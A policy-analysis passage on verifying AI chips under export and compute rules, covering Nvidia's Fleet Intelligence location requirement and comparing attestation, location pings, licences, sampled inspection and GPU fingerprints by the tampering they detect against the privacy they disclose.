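Nvidia at first rejected outside control of its chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had made less powerful to comply with US export rules. The regulator pointed to calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in advanced chips. Five days later Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the post that invoked the Clipper chip. In the same post, Nvidia accepted features such as "find my phone" because they are optional and the user controls them.

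Nvidia's own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, seemed to fit that principle because customers could choose whether to install it. When Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, the company confirmed to Reuters that it could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America.

On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang appeared in the Senate, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to help combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* similarly reports that cloud providers must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

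The software uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are in authorised places, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), adds that customers will use it to verify their GPUs' identity and location for BIS reviews, and that Nvidia will continue to inspect customers' sites. Nvidia gave no starting date and did not say whether the requirement covers equipment it has already sold. The report cautions against treating the software as a built-in GPS tracker or a remote off-switch.

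So the seller made the tool compulsory for some owners, as a condition of doing business, before any law required it. A customer can challenge a statute in court or lobby to change it, but a cloud company that depends on Nvidia's chips has little bargaining power over the terms of supply.

Fleet Intelligence, the commercial software Nvidia now requires, may also disclose far more than a narrow legal requirement for pings would. By default, it sends health data once a minute, or 525,600 times a year, while a monthly ping would produce 12 replies a year and no health data. This comparison assumes that neoclouds have to leave the default settings on.

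### What are the objections really about?

Some of the objections concern feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), he said Nvidia's representatives had never put anything in writing but had reacted in discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

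Foster supports the bill and is describing private conversations, so his account is weak evidence by itself. Nvidia's decision less than three weeks later to require its own location tool makes it more believable. But the two positions are partly compatible, because a check can work on customers who cooperate and still be untested against smugglers who have physical possession of the chips.

A commentary in Tech Policy Press goes further and argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale. Its better point is that a location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might be answering requests from a US company's customers in the region, or it might be training models in a cluster that a China-linked middleman runs. The commentary presents this as a reason not to track chips, but a government could just as easily take it as a reason to collect more information about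 who uses them. The Commerce Department already has new rules on remote access to GPU servers, which Nvidia plans to apply worldwide. A cloud company can't follow such rules without knowing who its customers are, so enforcing them depends on something closer to usage reporting.

Few critics identify a specific harm from disclosing that a chip is within 1,000 km of Singapore. Owners with secret sites have the most to lose, but the option of inspections doesn't help them, because an inspector learns the exact location.

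Objections to who holds the data are stronger. China's complaint about the H20 concerned a US company's chips and the influence of US lawmakers, and the same location records would presumably have troubled Beijing less in Chinese hands. A technical design can't remove this objection completely, because someone outside the owner's control has to receive the chip's reply, and in a system for enforcing US export rules that party will eventually answer to the US government. China has also opposed the bills on grounds unrelated to privacy. When lawmakers moved to add them to the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced the curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

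In 2025, Nvidia seemed to object mainly to compulsion, since it distinguished features that users control from features that others impose. Its new policy is hard to reconcile with that distinction. One explanation is that Nvidia never minded location data as long as it wrote the rules and ran the system. Another is that it changed its mind under pressure, with smuggling cases in the news and a Senate hearing days away. Huang's testimony at least partly supports the second explanation, since he said he had come to recognise that no company could stop smuggling alone. Either way, Nvidia now accepts compulsory checks on some customers, so its earlier objection can't have been absolute.

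All of these arguments involve commercial trust. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Marketplace (2025) that location tracking involved a level of surveillance that would make many potential buyers "rightly" uncomfortable. Restrictions could also encourage countries such as China to develop their own technology. On this view, buyers' suspicions can do damage even if the check reveals almost nothing. Supporters reply that tracking could help sales. Six companies that track sensitive shipments have argued that the bill would make US chip companies more competitive, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, though such companies might also profit from the bill.

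Some owners would still be tracked if the bill were rejected. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in some chip shipments they considered at high risk of diversion (Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025)). This targeting spares most buyers, but those affected cannot see what the devices send. With an open system of pings, every owner would at least know when the checks happened and could inspect the format of each message.

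Foster wants to go beyond location checks. Reuters reported in 2025 that his original plan combined tracking with a rule that would stop chips from booting without a proper export licence. The Chip Security Act left out the boot rule. Foster now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect.

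## Which audit features disclose least for the tampering they catch?

We compare audit features by weighing the tampering each one catches against the facts it discloses. Owners can tamper in five broad ways: altering a chip's firmware, copying its device identity key, bypassing the meter that counts its work, opening its protective enclosure, or moving the chip somewhere it shouldn't be. The table assumes the verifier already knows which chips to expect.

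| Audit feature | Altered firmware | Copied key | Bypassed meter | Opened enclosure | Missing chip | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified attestation | Yes | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Yes | Identity, time, rough amount |
| Anonymous attestation with a count per owner | Yes | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Yes, but not which one | The owner's identity, time, rough amount |
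| Licence for a named chip | No | No | No | No | Sometimes | Identity, time, rough amount |
| Broadcast licence | No | No | No | No | No | Nothing |
| Device log, read on site | No | No | Sometimes | If it has a broken-seal flag | Yes | Identity, location, amount; time and content if detailed |
| Location ping | No | No | No | Sometimes | Yes | Identity, rough location, time |
| Inspection of a random sample | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, within the sample | Identity and exact location, plus whatever the inspector sees |
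| GPU fingerprint | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Identity, permanently; time |

"Sometimes" means that the result depends on the design or on the traces an attack leaves. For example, attestation detects an opened enclosure only if opening it destroys the chip's keys, leaving the chip unable to respond. Petrie and Aarne suggest a simpler version: each chip frequently sends an "all OK" signal, and someone investigates any chip that fails to send it.

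A licence for a named chip is a poor audit feature because it discloses almost as much as identified attestation but catches very little tampering. Petrie's security blocks would make the licence harder to bypass, but the authorizer still wouldn't know if someone had bypassed it.

No remote feature reliably catches a bypassed meter, because the chip will sign whatever the meter reads. No feature in the table addresses a chip that was altered before it left the factory, either. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the defences against that kind of tampering and found none sufficient alone.

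### Silence is evidence only with an inventory

A chip that stops reporting is evidence of tampering only if someone knows that it should have reported. Suppose a regulator receives 9,900 valid attestations from a company. Without knowing how many chips the company owns, the regulator can't tell whether it owns 9,900 and all of them reported, or owns 10,000 and 100 are missing. To detect tampering from missing reports, the regulator therefore needs an inventory, which the owner has to disclose before any chip reports.

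How much the inventory discloses depends on how precisely the regulator wants to interpret silence.

| Inventory | What the regulator learns when 100 chips are silent | What the inventory discloses |
|---|---|---|
| A count for each owner | That 100 chips are missing | The size of each fleet |
| A list of device identities | Which 100 are missing | The owner of every chip |
| A list with addresses | Which 100, and where to start looking | The owner and location of every chip |

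The inventory also has to be kept up to date. Shavit proposes updating it whenever an owner resells or damages a chip, so over time it would become a history of sales and damage.

An owner could disclose less by sealing the list of 10,000 serial numbers with cryptographic commitments, like those that hide electricity readings. The inspector would choose 300 entries at random, and the owner would open only those, so the inspector would learn only the total and 300 serial numbers. The owner would also have to prove that no chip appeared twice. To check that the owner hadn't left any chips out, the inspector would need an independent total, such as the chip maker's sales figures.

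Most audit features help only with computing that a state declares, so chips that never entered the inventory need a separate check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates checking declared computing from making sure that a state has no undeclared computing, and Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave undeclared chips outside the scope of their network monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends following chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres, because developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories that could make suitable chips in 2023. The makers and sellers therefore already have much of the information in the inventory, and the new disclosure would be giving a regulator a combined copy.

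Even with a good inventory, a regulator can't be sure whether a silent chip has failed or been tampered with. Petrie and Aarne quote figures showing that Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, and that it confirmed hardware problems as the cause of 78 per cent of the unexpected ones. At the same rate, a fleet of 10,000 would have about five interruptions a day. A few silent chips would therefore be normal, and Petrie and Aarne expect that a company might report a small number of tampered chips as "lost". A regulator can respond by making the failure to produce a chip a violation in itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests treating a refusal to cooperate this way, and notes a precedent in nuclear non-proliferation.

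### Inspecting 300 chips out of 10,000

Inspectors can learn a lot about a fleet without hearing from every chip. Suppose an owner has 10,000 chips and has tampered with 100 of them, and inspectors choose 300 at random. Each tampered chip has a 3 per cent chance of being in the sample and a 97 per cent chance of escaping. The chance that all 100 escape is about 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8 per cent, so the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. For a fleet of N chips, of which t are tampered and s inspected:

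chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − s/N)^t

When fewer chips are tampered with, they are much harder to find, but they can also do less work. The last column is based on an assumed speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip.

| Tampered chips | Inspections for a 95 per cent chance | Time the tampered chips would need for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 30 | 116 days |
| 100 | About 300 | 3.2 years |
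| 10 | About 2,600 | 32 years |
| 1 | 9,500 | 317 years |

Sampling therefore suits a rule against very large training runs, because an owner who tampers with few enough chips to avoid being caught has too few tampered chips to break the rule quickly. It suits other rules less well. An export ban forbids diverting even ten chips, and Petrie and Aarne point out that a thief might need to compromise only one device to steal sensitive data.

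The formula assumes that an inspector who examines a tampered chip will recognise the tampering. If inspectors recognise it in only half of the tampered chips they examine, the chance of catching an owner with 100 tampered chips falls from 95 to 78 per cent, and they would have to examine about 600 chips to bring it back to 95. If the tampering leaves no trace, even inspecting the whole fleet won't reveal it.

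Seals make tampering more likely to leave traces, but they aren't perfect. Petrie and Aarne mention Cold War seals that an attacker could apparently break, though they doubt that anyone could do this to a large share of a data centre's chips without being noticed. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, on the website of the research institute MIRI, requires guards, access controls and checks that staff have wired and installed the devices correctly, in addition to seals, signing keys and hardware fingerprints.

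When tampering leaves a permanent trace, inspectors who miss it on one visit can still find it on a later one. If they examine a fresh sample of 300 chips every three months, they have a 26 per cent chance of catching an owner with ten tampered chips on the first visit, 70 per cent within a year and 91 per cent within two years.

Shavit's own formula also accounts for how long a training run lasts and how often chips save snapshots of a model's weights. A run of about 10²⁵ operations spread over a year needs at least 314 of Nvidia's H100 chips. For a fleet of 10,000 chips, the formula gives about 76 inspections a year for a 90 per cent chance of finding a chip with an incriminating snapshot. This applies only to runs of at least twice the legal limit, because snapshots from the first half of such a run would look the same as those from a permitted run.

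The staffing needs are modest. Shavit assumed that one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, which means one person could check 300 in less than four months. For ten million chips worldwide, Shavit estimated a need for 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

#### Comparing the records

Daily attestation of all 10,000 chips would produce 3.65 million dated records a year, while inspecting 300 of them would produce 300 records. Both methods also need an inventory. Even if it lists every chip, the inspectors would hold only 10,300 entries, less than 1/300 of the number from daily attestation.

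Counting records slightly understates what inspection discloses, because each visit reveals more than an attestation does. An inspector learns the exact address and may see how the owner has arranged the data centre. Owners can avoid this by sending the selected chips to a neutral site, as Shavit suggests, though this takes the chips out of service. The inspector would still have to check each serial number to confirm that the owner had sent the selected chip and hadn't secretly sold it.

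With attestation, a regulator could notice altered firmware or a missing chip within a day, whereas finding either through an annual sample might take months.

Ansari argues that perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension. The sampling figures fit this claim, but they also show how much privacy an owner can keep if the regulator accepts a 5 per cent chance of missing a large violation.

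### How badly does the owner want to cheat?

Whether tamper evidence is enough depends on how much the owner will spend on cheating and whether the owner minds being caught. CNAS, as quoted by O'Gara and colleagues, defines three settings on this basis. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers will spend little and badly want to avoid being caught. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend heavily but still want to avoid being caught. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very heavily and don't care who finds out.

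In the minimally adversarial setting, tamper evidence is enough, and attestation with only a few inspections might be too. Ansari expects commercial cheats to look mainly for flaws in the firmware and licence checks rather than attack the chip physically. Existing defences, such as signed firmware, can in principle stop most attacks on those flaws if chip makers implement them properly.

In the covertly adversarial setting, tamper evidence is enough only if inspectors visit. Petrie and Aarne place both companies under domestic regulation and states under a verification treaty in this setting, although states have far more resources. A company would have to limit knowledge of the tampering to a few trusted employees, because anyone who knew might become a whistleblower, while a state could involve hundreds of people. But Ansari considers it economically implausible even for a state to attack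 thousands of chips one at a time. A state is therefore more likely to tamper with a small number, which inspecting a sample might miss, or to corrupt the chips during manufacture, which seals can't reveal.

Tamper evidence is not enough in the openly adversarial setting, where the owner could expel the inspectors and start removing the controls from every chip. The regulator would know at once, but 10,000 unrestricted chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about twelve days. A 30-day licence would expire too late to prevent this, even if the owner had left the licence check intact.

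This setting calls for the self-disabling enclosures that Petrie and Aarne recommend, though they think states could probably defeat the best ones available today. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of false alarms adds up in a large cluster. If each chip had a one-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm each day, a fleet of 10,000 would lose an average of one chip a day.

### Fingerprints that nobody can copy or change

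Tee and Happel propose hardware fingerprints meant to make a copied key useless. Their program makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter. Manufacturing differences affect the order in which the units reach it, and that order forms the fingerprint.

A fixed fingerprint would be easy to record and replay, so the server sends a number, called a seed, that changes the race. Before the chip goes on sale, someone has to run the program with many seeds and store the results. The server later picks an unused seed and compares the chip's result with the stored one.

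Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented H200 GPUs, with ten runs for each of two seeds. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better of two runs did so 100 per cent of the time. But with so few GPUs, the true accuracy could be as low as 98.5 per cent, which would mean 150 false mismatches at every check in a fleet of 10,000. They have not yet shown that fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages, heats up or moves, or that an attacker couldn't simulate a chip well enough to fake its response.

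Fingerprints are also hard to combine with location pings, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. An attacker who found a way to run the program 1 per cent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel 2,900 km through optical fibre and back. Tee and Happel recognise that an attacker could use a faster program to hide that a chip has been moved.

Fingerprinting a chip reduces privacy permanently, since nobody can change the physical differences in a finished chip. Browser fingerprints can improve security, but they are also used to track users, according to Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2026) in *DRAWNAPART*. Adding GPU fingerprints to an existing tracking method extended the average time that a website could follow a device from 17.5 to 28 days, according to Bitdefender's *Researchers discover how to use GPU based fingerprinting for user tracking*. The underlying study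 covered 2,550 devices.

Even if a GPU gives only anonymous attestations, its owner may not be able to stop a customer from recognising it as one they rented before. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a way for an ordinary cloud customer to identify a physical GPU from its timing, without special hardware or the maker's key.

Fingerprints would do the least harm if inspectors used them only on sampled chips during a visit. Timing would then matter much less, and the registry would need only a few seeds per chip. Recording ten seeds would take about four minutes with the eight registration runs per seed that Tee and Happel used. Daily remote checks for five years would need 1,825 seeds, which would take nearly twelve hours to record for each chip. The registry would also be a target for theft, because anyone with the stored answers could impersonate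 the chips.

### Four combinations

No single feature both catches most tampering and discloses little, but some combinations come closer.

Broadcast renewal with sampled inspection of seals produces the fewest records. The chips send nothing to the authorizer, and inspectors collect information on 300 of them a year. Each sampled chip can also sign an attestation for the inspector, which adds a firmware check without sending a report over the network. Inspectors have to visit at short notice, or an owner could restore the approved firmware beforehand. If they find a violation, the authorizer can shut down the owner's chips by adding their device IDs to the next broadcast. It can do this only if the inventory lists those IDs, so sealing the list gives the owner more privacy but weakens enforcement.

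Anonymous attestation with a count per owner catches tampering faster and needs no visits unless something looks wrong. The regulator would receive a daily total from each owner and could notice within a day that 100 chips had stopped giving valid answers. It couldn't tell which 100, so the owner would have to identify them or let inspectors search. Attesting on one fixed day a month would reduce the totals disclosed each year from 365 to 12, but tampering could then go unnoticed for a month.

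Identified attestation with records held by a third party catches the most tampering of any remote option, because the third party can see which chips have stopped responding and whether one key is in use in two places. It would report only suspicious chips to the regulator, a division of roles similar to the one CSET recommends for location checks. It would still receive all 3.65 million records, but to notice that a chip has stopped responding, it needs only the date of that chip's last valid response. It could therefore overwrite the previous date each time and keep only 10,000 dates. Owners would have to trust it to do this, since they couldn't easily check that it had kept no copies.

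A sealed log opened only on challenge discloses almost nothing in an ordinary year. How much a challenge discloses depends on what the owner has to open. If inspectors requested annual totals for 300 chips, they would receive 300 numbers. Hourly logs for the same chips would give them 2.6 million, almost as many records as daily attestation produces. The log also catches little tampering, because a bypassed meter fills it with false readings.

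A sealed log also needs clear rules for challenges. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation. It recommends that both sides agree on increasing levels of disclosure and investigation, ending in a finding of error or malice. For an AI chip, the owner might first reveal the annual total, then the monthly totals, and then the roughly 730 hourly readings for the disputed month. The owner would have to reveal something about the work itself only if these figures didn't settle the matter.

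### A ranking, and what would change it

This ranking is for a covertly adversarial owner who has 10,000 chips and is subject to a rule against very large training runs. The readiness column applies Ansari's ratings to the parts of each combination.

| Rank | Combination | What outsiders hold after a year | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broadcast renewal and sampled inspection | An inventory and 300 inspection records | Inspection is possible now; licences enforced by hardware need research |
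| 2 | Anonymous attestation and a count per owner | One count and 365 daily totals | Attestation that can resist states needs research; Ansari doesn't rate an anonymous version |
| 3 | Identified attestation held by a third party | An inventory and up to 3.65 million dated records | Near-term with commercial technology; a version that can resist states needs research |
| 4 | A sealed log alone | A sealed record for each chip, plus anything opened on challenge | Secure meters need research |

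Broadcast renewal with sampled inspection ranks first because it can catch the widest range of physical tampering and gives outsiders no continuous record of when chips are on. Its slowness matters less under this rule because 100 tampered chips would take more than three years to reach the threshold. Inspectors could also start before the licences are ready, beginning with an inventory and seals.

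Anonymous attestation ranks above identified attestation because it catches nearly as much tampering without creating a history of each chip. The privacy gain is small for a large company, whose daily totals are revealing either way. If a rule had to start with today's chips, identified attestation would rank second, because Nvidia's GPUs already support it.

A sealed log ranks last only when it replaces the other audit features. If a rule limits the total amount of computing, adding a sealed log to sampled inspection is worth more than adding either form of attestation, because seals and firmware checks can't show how much work a chip has done.

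For a rule against smuggling, identified attestation and location pings would rank first. Finding ten missing chips by random inspection would take about 2,600 visits, whereas checking responses against a list of expected chips shows which ten have stopped responding. The regulator would still need inspectors to find out why.

The ranking would also change for secret sites. A defence ministry might agree to disclose daily totals from a cluster that it would never let a foreign inspector enter. Unless the ministry could send the sampled chips elsewhere for inspection, anonymous attestation would rank first, though it might refuse to disclose even the totals.

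If attackers learned to tamper without leaving marks, sampled inspection would lose most of its advantage. Both kinds of attestation would lose most of theirs if keys became cheap to copy, which might justify using fingerprints even though they are permanent.

None of the four combinations would be enough against an owner willing to cheat openly. The regulator would need chips that disable themselves when someone tampers with them, or licences that expire before the owner could finish a forbidden run, which for this fleet means licences of less than twelve days.
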